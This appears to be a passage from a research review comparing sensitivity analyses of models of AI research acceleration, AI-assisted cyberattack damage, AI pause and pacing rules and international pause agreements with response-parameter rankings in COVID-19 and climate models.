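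In the model, AI research consists of many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of research it produces on them per unit of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress. Improving only capability spreads the same chips over more tasks without increasing the total amount of AI labour. Progress therefore accelerates only if both improve fast enough.

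Tadepalli measures each by a return, the number of doublings that one doubling of cumulative research effort produces:

efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research staff

capability return = (task-length index × software share × growth of time horizon) / ((1 − substitution) × growth of research staff)

An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The software share is the part of the time horizon's growth that comes from better algorithms instead of more computing power. A higher task-length index means that less research work consists of very long tasks, so a longer time horizon automates more of what remains. Substitution measures how far extra output on one task can make up for a shortage on another. Progress accelerates if both returns exceed 1.

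| Input | Baseline | Range | First-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 0.45 |
| Growth of research staff | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 0.11 |
| Task-length index | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 0.02 |
| Substitution | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Software share | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 0.01 |
| Growth of time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | 0.00 |

Growth rates are in natural-log units per year, so 0.69 is a doubling. At the baseline, the efficiency return is 0.92/0.86 = 1.07, just above the threshold of 1, and the capability return is 3.45. Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the six inputs, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an acceleration, because the input distributions only span the published evidence, which is noisy and mostly describes past AI development.

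The output of the sensitivity analysis is whether or not a draw accelerates. Learning efficiency growth would remove 45% of the variance in this output, and learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%, so the total index of efficiency growth is 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. The six first-order indices sum to 0.61. The remaining 0.39 comes from interactions, of which 0.31 involves efficiency growth and 0.08 involves only the other five inputs.

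Interactions are typically large when an output depends on crossing a threshold, as in the earlier examples of whether a response arrives in time. Among the 20% of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, none accelerate, so the other inputs make no difference. Among the 20% with the fastest, 85% accelerate, and most of the rest don't because capability improves too slowly.

Tadepalli concludes that efficiency growth accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined, 45% against 24%. That comparison leaves out interactions between inputs. Treating the other five inputs as one gives Shapley effects of about 60% for efficiency growth and 40% for the rest, which is a smaller ratio.

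The variance shares here also depend on the choice of output. With the distributions in the table, if the output were the logarithm of the efficiency return, efficiency growth would account for about 85% of the variance and staff growth for about 15%, with no interactions, and the capability inputs would contribute nothing.

A tornado diagram drawn from the baseline would also show empty bars for all four capability inputs. Moving any one of them to the unfavourable end of its range leaves the capability return above 1.3, so the answer stays yes. But moving the task-length index and the substitution to their unfavourable ends together lowers the return to about 0.5, and the answer becomes no. The baseline is also a favourable starting point, since the median capability return over all draws is only 2.01.

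These four inputs have a joint total index of about 0.25, even though their first-order indices sum to just 0.05, so the low first-order indices don't justify fixing them. The efficiency condition holds in 56% of draws, and the capability condition fails in one in eight of those. If the growth of efficiency and of staff were already known, the remaining variance would therefore be roughly 0.56 × 1/8 × 7/8 = 0.06, about a quarter of the total variance of 0.25.

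The ranking also depends on the range for efficiency growth. Tadepalli pooled four estimates: 1.17 a year from the falling price of running AI models, 0.99 and 0.92 from studies of training, and 0.09 from a study that counted only improvements that work equally well at any scale. The pooled range starts at 0.42, which excludes the last estimate. This is defensible because most of the gains in that study came from changes that work better at larger scale. But if 0.09 were right, no draw would show acceleration.

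Tadepalli lists several omissions from the model, including the computing power that experiments need, which could be a major bottleneck, and AI that chooses research directions better than any human. The model also has no input for society's response, though Tadepalli discusses one possibility, a cap on efficiency growth that holds the efficiency return at 1 or below. This would prevent an acceleration in the model. The cap would have to lower the return by only about 6% at the baseline, but by about 57% at the top of the range for efficiency growth with staff growth at its baseline. A regulator would therefore need to choose the strength of the cap without knowing the value of the input that contributes most to the spread.

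### When AI might automate AI research

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) presents another model, which estimates when AI will do nearly all AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also produced the time-horizon measurements that Tadepalli uses.

In this model, humans work only on the tasks that AI cannot yet do, so automation concentrates their labour on fewer tasks. Research also depends on computing power, and research results make software more efficient, which automates further tasks. Two of the model's eight parameters slow this loop. One measures how much harder software improvements become as more are made. The other, here called automation slowness, measures how much effective computing power must increase to raise the automated share of research.

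METR gives most parameters a range and samples them together. For the sensitivity analysis, it fixes one parameter at each of several values, samples the others, and plots the median year in which AI reaches 99% automation. A first-order index uses a similar calculation, but with an average instead of a median. METR's results don't depend on a baseline for the other parameters, but the analysis doesn't measure interactions or each parameter's share of the variance.

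The two parameters that slow the loop delay automation most, and the others have modest effects. A difficulty parameter of 0.9, near the top of its range of 0.3 to 1, moves the median only to 2034. Automation slowness must exceed 3.6 to move it to 2036. At 3.6, raising the automated share from 50% to 73% takes about 37 times as much effective computing power. METR concludes that a later date would require high values of both parameters, but its range for automation slowness extends to 4.2, so slowness alone could be enough.

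METR and Tadepalli agree that the measurement of software progress is a central uncertainty, but automation matters a great deal for METR's date and little for Tadepalli's yes-or-no outcome. This difference could come from the choice of output. Slower automation always delays a date, but it changes a yes to a no only if it pushes the capability return below 1, and that return is usually well above 1.

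Unlike Tadepalli, METR treats the growth rate of software efficiency as certain, assuming a fivefold annual improvement as of January 2026. This is 1.61 in Tadepalli's units, compared with a baseline of 0.92. In Tadepalli's model, growth at that rate would satisfy the efficiency condition in every draw and raise the share of draws that accelerate from 49% to about 85%. Because METR uses a single value, its analysis cannot show how much the rate matters, although Tadepalli ranks it as the most influential input.

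METR wrote its model as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Project's, which has 33 parameters. The main complaint concerns one of them, the doubling difficulty growth factor, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon become easier or harder. If the first doubling took four months, for example, ten doublings would take 40 months if all took equally long, 26 months if each took 10% less time than the last, and 64 months if each took 10% more.

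According to METR, this factor could move the date at which AI fully automates coding from 2028 to 2049. METR considers the time horizon too poorly defined to settle its value and prefers more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up researchers' work. It therefore left the time horizon out of its own model and assumed that growth does not become faster than exponential.

The 21-year swing is the difference between the results for two possible values of one parameter, like a bar in a tornado diagram. It doesn't account for how probable those values are, so it can't show what share of the variance the parameter explains. The swing is still a good reason to examine the parameter closely, but METR's own model can't be used for this because it omits the parameter. METR found that the larger model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification, but that finding concerns the general picture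 of the 2030s, which a simple model can reproduce while understating the spread.

METR expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. But its model leaves out a deliberate slowdown. In the model, research staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year, and computing power follows a similar fixed schedule. A law restricting computing power would change that schedule, but the sensitivity analysis never varies it.

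### The harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks

Research on misuse has moved closer to estimating harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, using the expert-based method described in its companion paper. Each model calculates the expected economic damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.

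Nine security experts estimated how AI would change these factors in one of the nine scenarios, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts for all the scenarios, and one human expert checked the simulated estimates for implausible values. Both kinds of estimate depended on how well AI systems perform on two tests of hacking skill. A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the factors into a distribution of damage.

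In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time raised the expected damage above the level without AI. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios. These results concern the level of risk, and the factors that raise it are not necessarily those that contribute most to the spread.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, so the quantities might dominate the spread. If the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage each spanned a factor of 10, and the estimates of the success probability spanned a factor of 2, each of the three quantities would account for about 32% of the variance of the logarithm of damage, and the probability for about 3%. This is because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so their variances add up. These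 ranges are invented, but they show how a factor that AI clearly raises could contribute almost nothing to the spread.

The simulated experts gave probabilities similar to those of the human experts. For the quantities, they often predicted smaller increases, and they were less uncertain overall, especially about more capable AI. Their narrower ranges could change which inputs seem important, just as a narrower range for the strength changed the ranking in the example model. Simulated experts make it practical to estimate hundreds of parameters, but agreement among them is weak evidence that a parameter is well understood.

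None of the four factors represents society's response, though Murray and colleagues criticize the response that AI companies now plan, in which a test result above some threshold triggers a fixed list of safeguards. Such a plan specifies the trigger in the example model but not the strength of the response. Companies cannot tell how much the safeguards reduce the risk because nobody measures the risk itself.

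### Pausing and pacing AI development

Two papers published in autumn 2026 include deliberate slowdowns in models of catastrophe. In the paper on risk ceilings and development deadlines, Gan models a takeoff period that starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of catastrophe, a figure from the AI Futures Project that Gan's race model also uses. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the hazard in all later months. At the productivity Gan fits to the AI Futures Project's example, one month of research at the usual effort lowers it by 8.3%.

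Gan compares six rules for slowing or redirecting development. Compute floors reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research. A pause can move the computing power it frees to either safety research or customers. A ceiling limits the hazard in any month, and a model lag makes developers use older AI systems for their research. A safety floor moves computing power from customers to safety research without slowing development. The other five rules each delay some stage of development by 12 months.

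Gan repeats the comparison for ten versions of the model to test how much the results depend on assumptions about safety research. In some versions, for example, research is less productive, knowledge loses value as AI advances, or danger continues after the takeoff period. The following table gives the fall in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points. A negative number means the rule makes a catastrophe more likely.

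| Rule | Main version | Worst of ten versions | Best of ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 58.6 | 15.3 | 70.9 |
| Pause with safety research | 54.8 | 20.8 | 67.8 |
| Safety floor | 29.1 | 7.4 | 43.7 |
| Pause that serves customers | 12.3 | 6.4 | 16.7 |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | 10.5 | −24.5 | 73.7 |
| Model lag | 6.8 | −12.1 | 36.0 |

The ceiling can raise total risk because it keeps monthly hazard low by prolonging development, and many months of moderate hazard can add up to more than a few months of high hazard.

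Gan doesn't divide the variance of these results among their causes, but the 60 published numbers are enough to calculate the shares. If each rule and each version is equally likely, the choice of rule explains 45% of the variance, the version of safety research 35%, and their interaction 20%. Most of the interaction comes from the ceiling, which is the best rule in some versions and the worst in others. Without the ceiling, the choice of rule explains 68%, the version 26%, and the interaction 6%.

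This comes close to a ranking that includes the form of a response, but it has two weaknesses. The rules differ both in form and in how much computing power they give to safety research, so the 45% combines the effects of form and strength. Gan also starts each pause in its best month and adjusts the other rules to use exactly a year of delay. Real governments are unlikely to pick the best month. Always using it removes timing from the spread, just as using a fixed month would, so the analysis does not measure how much timing adds to it.

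Gan studies timing separately by comparing the benefit and harm of each month of pause. The benefit is the new safety knowledge multiplied by the hazard still to come, and the harm is the hazard from existing AI systems, which continues during a pause. At the start of the takeoff period, a month of pause with the usual safety effort reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117. The reduction shrinks as development advances, and from month 15.9 a pause adds more hazard than it removes.

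The best month to start a pause also depends on how safety research works. A 12-month pause at the very start, with extra safety research, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, and any later start lowers it less. The start is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff period. If half of the knowledge also loses its value along the way, the best start moves to month 9.2. Waiting until then lowers the probability by 47.9 points, only 3.1 points more than a pause at the start.

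The timing matters more if safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the probability by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and developers later pass through the most dangerous stages faster. The effect switches from lowering the probability to raising it in month 12.8, and the same pause in month 15 raises it by 7.7 points. The example model's assumption that a late response cannot add danger is therefore too optimistic for this kind of pause.

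The productivity of safety research also determines how long a ceiling delays development. Rules that fix shares of computing power cause the same delay however productive the research is, so uncertainty about productivity affects only the risk. Under a ceiling, it affects the delay instead, which is 12 months at the fitted productivity, 25 months at half that productivity, and 52 months at a quarter. Estimates of a ceiling's delay or cost therefore depend on the same unknown quantity as its strength.

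Gan also asks whether a government could promise both a ceiling and a maximum delay of 12 months. Below 0.57 times the fitted productivity, no rule would let it keep both promises. Above 0.69 times, it could keep both by putting all computing power into safety research for a year and then resuming development at the original pace. Between the two values, the question is open.

These bounds hardly depend on some of the most disputed inputs. They are the same whether the full-speed probability of catastrophe is 75%, 25%, 10% or 5%, because Gan scales the ceiling in proportion to that probability. Doubling the takeoff period to 36 months lowers them only to 0.50 and 0.59. People who disagree about how likely catastrophe is could therefore agree on how productive safety research must be to keep the two promises, if they accept a ceiling proportional to their own estimate of the risk.

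Other conclusions depend on what stays fixed while productivity varies. If Gan halves the productivity and adjusts the hazards to keep the full-speed probability at 75%, the ceiling raises the probability by 6.6 points. If the hazards stay the same, the full-speed probability rises to 93.5%, and the ceiling lowers it by 5.4 points. The first calculation suits someone who is confident of the 75%, and the second suits someone who is confident of how dangerous each stage of AI is without safety research. They would disagree about whether the ceiling helps, even though both calculations are arithmetically correct.

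### How long an agreement can last

A response by one country may not be enough if a rival keeps developing AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a pause agreement between a leading country and a rival about six months behind it. A country that secretly resumes development gains an advantage unless the other notices and restarts its own programme in time. The model therefore includes the time needed to detect the violation and the time needed to act on it. Together these must be shorter than the time the rival needs to catch up, which serves as the danger window.

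This window shrinks during the agreement. Chips keep accumulating while both countries pause, so a secret programme that starts later progresses faster. The rival would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years.

In the model, each country pays for monitoring, and better monitoring detects a violation sooner on average. The agreement works if monitoring is good enough to deter cheating and cheap enough that both countries still prefer the agreement to a race. With the paper's assumed costs and benefits, this requires a response window of at least 6.9 months, and the rival's catch-up time falls below that in month 18.9. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different dates.

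| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example, with no delay in restarting | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never holds |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes 1.7 months | 12 |
| Restarting takes more than 5.1 months | never holds |

The last two rows follow from the same formulas, since a delay in restarting shortens the window by the length of the delay. A lag of 1.7 months cuts almost seven months from the agreement because the window is already short and keeps shrinking.

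Monitoring that deters cheating would not necessarily catch it. In the main example, the cheapest monitoring that works at the start detects a secret programme in time in only about 32% of cases, and the most expensive monitoring that both countries would accept does so in only about 49%. The agreement relies on each country deciding that cheating isn't worth the risk, so its strength depends on how much leaders value winning, and the paper has no evidence on that.

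The assumption about when the danger ends matters even more than the length of the pause. If the hazard in both countries stops once either of them completes the takeoff period, a joint pause of 12 months leaves a 27% probability of a global catastrophe, and a pause of 24 months leaves 7%. If each country's hazard continues until it completes its own takeoff period, the 24-month pause leaves 79%. Changing this rule therefore changes the result by 72 percentage points, compared with 20 for doubling the pause. The rule is part of the model's structure, so an analysis that varied only the numerical inputs would miss its effect.

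### A ranking of the response parameters

Each of the four response parameters resembles an input in at least one of the two papers, but the papers vary these inputs in different models and examine different outputs.

| Response parameter | Closest input | Values tried |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Month in which a pause starts | Any month of the takeoff period |
| Lag | Time to detect a violation and restart | Several monitoring costs; no restart delay in the main example |
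| Strength | Productivity of safety research | From zero to twice the fitted value |
| Form | Choice among the rules for pacing development | Six rules |

No published global sensitivity analysis appears to rank the trigger, lag, strength and form of society's response by how much each affects an estimate of AI catastrophe. Readers cannot build this ranking from the available results either. In the agreement model, a longer lag ends cooperation earlier, while in the pacing model, a later pause changes the probability of catastrophe, and there is no common scale for comparing a month of cooperation with a percentage point of risk.

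The missing interactions are probably important. In the pacing model, a pause in month 15 raises the risk if safety research achieves nothing, but a pause in month 9 can be the best choice if research becomes more productive over time. The effect of the trigger therefore depends on the strength, and separate runs for each cannot measure how much of the spread comes from the two combined. Gan's race model has the same problem.

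A global analysis would not require much computing power. Gan gives formulas for much of the pacing model, and a program could randomly draw the starting month, the delay before the pause takes effect, the productivity of safety research and the choice of rule for each run. Choosing the distributions would be harder. Gan tries productivities from a tenth to twice the fitted value without saying how likely each is, and notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

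## Which response parameters matter in climate and epidemic models

Some epidemic and climate models already include society's reaction, such as lockdowns, isolation of patients, or changes in emissions after people notice extreme weather. Researchers have ranked the parameters of that reaction alongside those of the hazard itself. These rankings are the most direct evidence available on how the trigger, lag, strength and form of a response compare in importance.

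### The lag of the Italian lockdown

Lu and Borgonovo (2020), in *Is Time to Intervention in the COVID-19 Outbreak Really Important?*, used a model that moves people between seven groups, such as susceptible, infectious and quarantined. When they assumed that Italy's national lockdown took full effect on 9 March 2020, the day it was imposed, the model greatly underestimated infections up to 20 April and reproduced only 39% of the variation in the data. It reproduced 57% with a one-day delay and 99% with a five-day delay, the longest they compared. Changing the initial number of infected people or the quarantine rate (how quickly infectious people enter quarantine) did not give a satisfactory fit, which suggests that the lockdown took effect with a lag.

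They then ran the model a million times with six uncertain inputs and recorded the total number of infections by 20 April. The totals averaged about 178,000 with a standard deviation of 90,000, and the actual count was 181,228. The date the lockdown took effect ranked first by first-order index, by total index, and by a measure that, like Borgonovo's delta, compares whole distributions. Depending on the measure, it was 4.7 to 6.2 times as important as the quarantine rate, which ranked second. Delaying the lockdown by seven days roughly quadrupled median infections.

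The trigger was fixed at 9 March, so the date reflects only the lag. The inputs that come closest to measuring the strength of the response are the quarantine rate and the protection rate, which is the rate at which the lockdown moves susceptible people out of the virus's reach. The lag ranged from 0 to 7 days, but the protection rate varied by only 10% in either direction and the quarantine rate by 30%. These narrow ranges make the lag look more influential by comparison.

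The range for the lag is also wide compared with what the data suggested. Suppose each day of delay multiplies infections by the same factor, and that seven days quadruple them. Narrowing the range to 4 to 6 days would then cut the variance due to the lag to about a fifth, and the quarantine rate would be about as influential as the lag.

Some of the fitted values are also implausible. The average time between infection and becoming infectious (the latent time) is 2.2 days before the lockdown and 14.2 days after it, although a lockdown can't change how the virus develops in the body. The fitted latent times probably compensate for other errors.

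Lu and Borgonovo report that interactions account for less than 8% of the variance and that the total indices sum to about 1.17. If every interaction involved only two inputs, that sum would mean interactions account for about 17% of the variance. Either the 8% is too low or the typical interaction involves at least three inputs.

Lu and Borgonovo (2023) later analyzed Italy and the United States, testing both correlated and uncorrelated inputs. They again found that the quarantine rate and the intervention time were the main drivers of uncertainty, and that both took part in the most relevant interactions. *Direction of impact for explainable risk assessment modeling* reuses the model for Lombardy with the 2020 paper's ranges, so it can't show whether the ranking depends on those ranges.

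### Three of CovidSim's 940 inputs

The British government relied partly on CovidSim, a simulation from Imperial College London, when it chose its COVID-19 policy in March and April 2020. The program simulates individuals who meet in households, schools, universities and workplaces. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) counted 940 inputs in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*. They tried 60 in exploratory analyses and kept 19 for the final one, which used 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios.

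Three inputs accounted for about 50% of the variance in cumulative deaths in one scenario and 67% in the other, by first-order index. Two describe the response: how far social distancing reduces contacts (its strength) and the delay before people with symptoms start to isolate (its lag). The third is the latent period, a property of the disease that dominated only briefly, early in the epidemic. The first-order indices of all 19 inputs summed to a little under 80% and roughly 90% in the two scenarios, which leaves 10% to 20% for interactions.

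CovidSim also has an explicit trigger for social distancing and school closures, which begin when weekly intensive care admissions exceed one threshold and end when they fall below another. Edeling and colleagues held both thresholds fixed within each scenario, so the trigger has no sensitivity index. Comparing the two scenarios doesn't isolate its effect, because they also differ in how contagious the virus is. The model predicted fewer deaths in the stricter scenario (starting at 60 admissions and ending at 15) than in the looser one (starting at 400 and ending at 300), but with greater relative uncertainty. On average, the ratio of standard deviation to mean was 3.1 times as large for the output as for the inputs in the stricter scenario, compared with 2.0 times in the looser one.

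The choice of the 19 inputs could have missed some that matter mainly in combination with others. Many of the 880 untested inputs, such as those for vaccination, had no role in the COVID-19 simulations, and CovidSim's developers advised on the rest. But the sampling program that picked the 19 from the 60 tested inputs starts with every input at a central value and moves each one separately. It tests inputs in combination only after selecting each of them individually. In the short window of the example model, this procedure would probably discard the strength, which had no bar in the tornado diagram.

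Neither scenario's range of predictions captured the British death count well. The simulated epidemic started too slowly, and Edeling and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about the inputs was only part of the problem. The CovidSim team had not claimed to predict deaths over the following months. Still, when a model doesn't match the data, its ranking of inputs is better evidence about the model than about the epidemic.

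### Contact tracing and mpox

*Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies* compares four ways of lifting restrictions. For contact tracing, speed again mattered more than coverage, with the time tracing takes having more influence than the probability of tracing an exposed person. In the terms of the example, the lag mattered more than one component of the strength. Contact tracing was the strategy most likely to keep the peak number of intensive-care patients below the capacity of 109 beds per million people. It was also more likely than two of the other strategies to let that number rise above 400, so its ranking depends on whether a government cares more about staying within capacity or avoiding the worst outcomes.

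Borgonovo, Lu and Rabitti, in *Sensitivity analysis of pandemic models can support effective policy decisions*, cite two modelling exercises in which the parameters of the intervention mattered more than those of the disease. They suggest that such findings can help governments set priorities. An analysis can support that comparison only if it varies both kinds of parameter together. *Estimating the relative importance of epidemiological and behavioural parameters*, a study of mpox that uses total Sobol indices, analyses disease and behaviour separately from public health measures, fixing the other parameters at their calibrated values. So its indices can't show whether a vaccination campaign matters more than a change in behaviour, or how the two interact.

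### Climate models in which people react to the weather

In most of these epidemic models, the analyst decides when the response starts, but a response can also depend on the danger itself. Park, Kim and Lee (2021), in *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics*, modelled people changing their behaviour as an epidemic develops. A relatively small feedback, with a constant of 0.02, delayed the peak by up to 50%.

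*Linking models of human behaviour and climate alters projected climate change* (Beckage et al., 2018) adds a similar loop to the C-ROADS climate model. Higher temperatures cause more extreme events, which people notice and gradually forget. Their behaviour depends on the risk they perceive from the events they remember, on the perceived social norm (what they think others do or approve of), and on perceived control (how easy they think it is to change). Emissions rise or fall with their behaviour, which changes the next year's temperature.

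The researchers compared three forms of response to extreme events:

- A logistic response reacts strongly to the first additional events and little to later ones.
- A cubic response hardly reacts at first but becomes strong when events are frequent.
- A linear response has a constant, moderate sensitivity.

These curves describe how the response grows with the danger, whereas the form in the example model describes how it grows over time. The study also compared reversible changes, such as driving less, with lasting ones, such as insulating a house, which accumulate from year to year.

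They ran 766,656 combinations of these structures and parameter values. They then ranked the inputs with a regression tree, which repeatedly splits the runs into two groups whose average temperatures differ as much as possible. The most influential inputs were the form of the response, the interaction of social norms with perceived control, and whether changes lasted. How quickly people noticed or forgot events had little effect except in the most extreme runs.

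Warming by 2100 was 4.9 °C without the social model and ranged from 3.4 to 6.2 °C with it. The logistic response spanned that whole range, while the cubic response had the narrowest range, 3.6 to 5.2 °C. With reversible changes only, warming stayed between 4.8 and 5.0 °C for every form of response.

A fast-reacting form could raise or lower the temperature. The following averages cover only lasting changes and are grouped by the social norm, on a scale from 0 to 1.

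| Social norm | Logistic or linear response | Cubic response |
|---|---|---|
| Favours cutting emissions (0.55 or more) | 4.3 °C | 4.8 °C |
| Does not favour it (below 0.35) | 5.3 °C | 5.0 °C |

The logistic and linear forms amplify whatever the norm encourages. Averaged over all norms, the two columns would differ by only about 0.1 °C because the effects cancel, as in the earlier example with strengths from −1 to 1. A first-order index would therefore make the form look unimportant.

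Beckage and colleagues compared the 2.8 °C range from behaviour with the 3.5 °C range they obtained by varying climate sensitivity alone, and concluded that researchers should put similar effort into quantifying both. But similar ranges can have very different variances. The tree divides the runs into 13 final groups, and the standard deviation of the groups' average temperatures, weighted by size, is only about 0.3 °C. It is this small because half of all runs have reversible changes and stay close to 4.9 °C. Temperatures spread evenly over 3.5 °C would have a standard deviation of 1.0 °C, and so about ten times the variance. Including the variation within groups would narrow this gap but probably not close it.

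The ranges also differ in that the behavioural one includes the most extreme combinations on a grid, while the physical one covers only the values of climate sensitivity that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considered likely. Fixed limits on behaviour kept emissions from changing by more than 5% a year or falling below 20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Removing the 20-billion-tonne minimum lowered the coolest result by another 0.6 °C.

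### From public opinion to climate policy

*Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, 2022) includes politics in a climate model. People in the model support, oppose or are neutral about climate policy, and they influence each other. Public opinion affects a carbon price, which lowers emissions. The researchers ran the model 100,000 times with 22 uncertain parameters and sorted the resulting pathways into five clusters.

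| Cluster | Share of runs | Warming by 2091–2100 | Typical parameter values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal path | 48.4% | 2.3 °C | Close to average |
| Aggressive action | 28.2% | 1.8 °C | Persuasive supporters, effective technology, short lag between countries |
| Technical challenges | 18.0% | 3.0 °C | Ineffective technology that improves little with use |
| Delayed recognition | 3.6% | 3.1 °C | Slow political system, people who get used to warmer weather |
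| Little and late | 1.8% | 3.6 °C | As above, plus a public divided into separate groups |

The modal path and the technical-challenges cluster have about the same carbon price but differ by 0.7 °C, so the difference comes from strength, here the effect of a given policy on emissions. The last two clusters contain only 5.4% of the runs but account for about a quarter of the between-cluster variance in temperature. In these runs, political delay produces rare but bad outcomes.

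Moore and colleagues ranked the parameters by using random forests, which are large collections of regression trees, to predict the carbon price in 2030 and total emissions from 2020 to 2100. A parameter ranks higher if it usually appears nearer the top of the trees. The top-ranked parameters describe how strongly people influence each other, how separate the opinion groups are, how readily political institutions respond, whether people notice climate change, and how well technology reduces emissions. This method shows which parameters matter most for prediction but doesn't divide the variance among them.

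Status quo bias, one of the leading parameters, combines a trigger and a lag. A high value means that a policy change needs a larger majority and then happens more slowly. An analyst who found this parameter influential couldn't tell whether governments start too late or move too slowly.

To narrow the ranges of some parameters, the researchers compared 20,000 runs with opinion surveys and carbon prices from nine rich countries between 2013 and 2020, and gave more weight to parameter values that fitted better. They did not do this for eleven other parameters. The data suggested that people rarely change their opinions and that their own perception of climate change plays a small part. The data showed much less about the policy parameters, beyond some evidence of status quo bias. The parameters closest to a government's trigger and lag therefore remained uncertain.

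### What carries over to AI models

The table matches the inputs of the four main studies to the parameters of a response function.

| Study | Trigger | Lag | Strength | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Borgonovo | Lockdown date, fixed | 0 to 7 days | Quarantine and protection rates | Sudden step, fixed |
| Edeling and colleagues | Intensive-care admissions, fixed | Delay before isolation | Effect of distancing on contacts | On and off, fixed |
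| Beckage and colleagues | Extreme events people remember | Yearly limit on change, fixed | Social norms and perceived control | Three curves, lasting or reversible changes |
| Moore and colleagues | Majority needed for a policy | Slow politics, delay between countries | Effectiveness of technology | Whether one policy helps or hinders the next |

Neither epidemic study varied the trigger or the form of the response, so their results don't show whether these matter less than lag or strength. Form was among the leading inputs in the climate study that compared forms directly, which supports including a switch variable for it in an AI model. In the climate models, as in Gan's pacing model, a response can also worsen outcomes.

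The ranking of response above hazard is harder to transfer to AI catastrophe models. By the time of these studies, researchers had daily case counts, and Lu and Borgonovo varied the infection rate by only 10%. Nobody has measured the monthly hazard of an AI catastrophe. The long window of the example model shows how uncertainty in the hazard h affects the ranking when the output is the cumulative hazard H.

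| Range of h per month | Variance from h alone | Variance from the response alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.009 to 0.011 | 5% | 95% | Below 1% |
| 0 to 0.02 | 80% | 15% | 5% |

The response here means the trigger, lag and strength as a group, with the same distributions in both rows. It accounts for most of the spread if the hazard is known to within 10%, but little of it if the hazard could be anything from zero to twice its central value. The epidemic results are therefore weak evidence that research on society's response would narrow an estimate of AI risk more than research on the hazard itself.

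The modest interactions in the epidemic studies may not apply to AI models either. In the Italian analysis, the lockdown took effect by 16 March at the latest, five weeks before the final count, so every response had time to work, much as in the long window. If AI development moves fast enough for a response to take effect only after the window ends, interactions could be several times larger, as they are in the short window.

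Epidemics and extreme weather also give repeated warnings. People react to rising case counts or more frequent heatwaves, so a worse hazard tends to produce an earlier or stronger response. In some versions of the model by Beckage and colleagues, this feedback reduced an assumed climate sensitivity of 6 °C to an effective 3.3 °C. AI could have a similar feedback only if dangerous systems cause visible, survivable accidents first. An analyst who doubts this could let the response trigger depend on the hazard in some runs but not in others, and compare the sensitivity indices.

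Evidence from other fields may help most with estimating the lag. The five-day lag for a lockdown is a poor guide to the lag for a licensing law or a treaty, but the method could be reused. Lu and Borgonovo estimated the lag from the date of the order and the later course of infections. Researchers could do something similar for AI rules with a measurable effect, such as a limit on computing power, by comparing the date of the rule with the date on which companies' use of chips changed. The strength of the response is harder to estimate this way, because a fall in chip use doesn't show how much of the hazard has gone.
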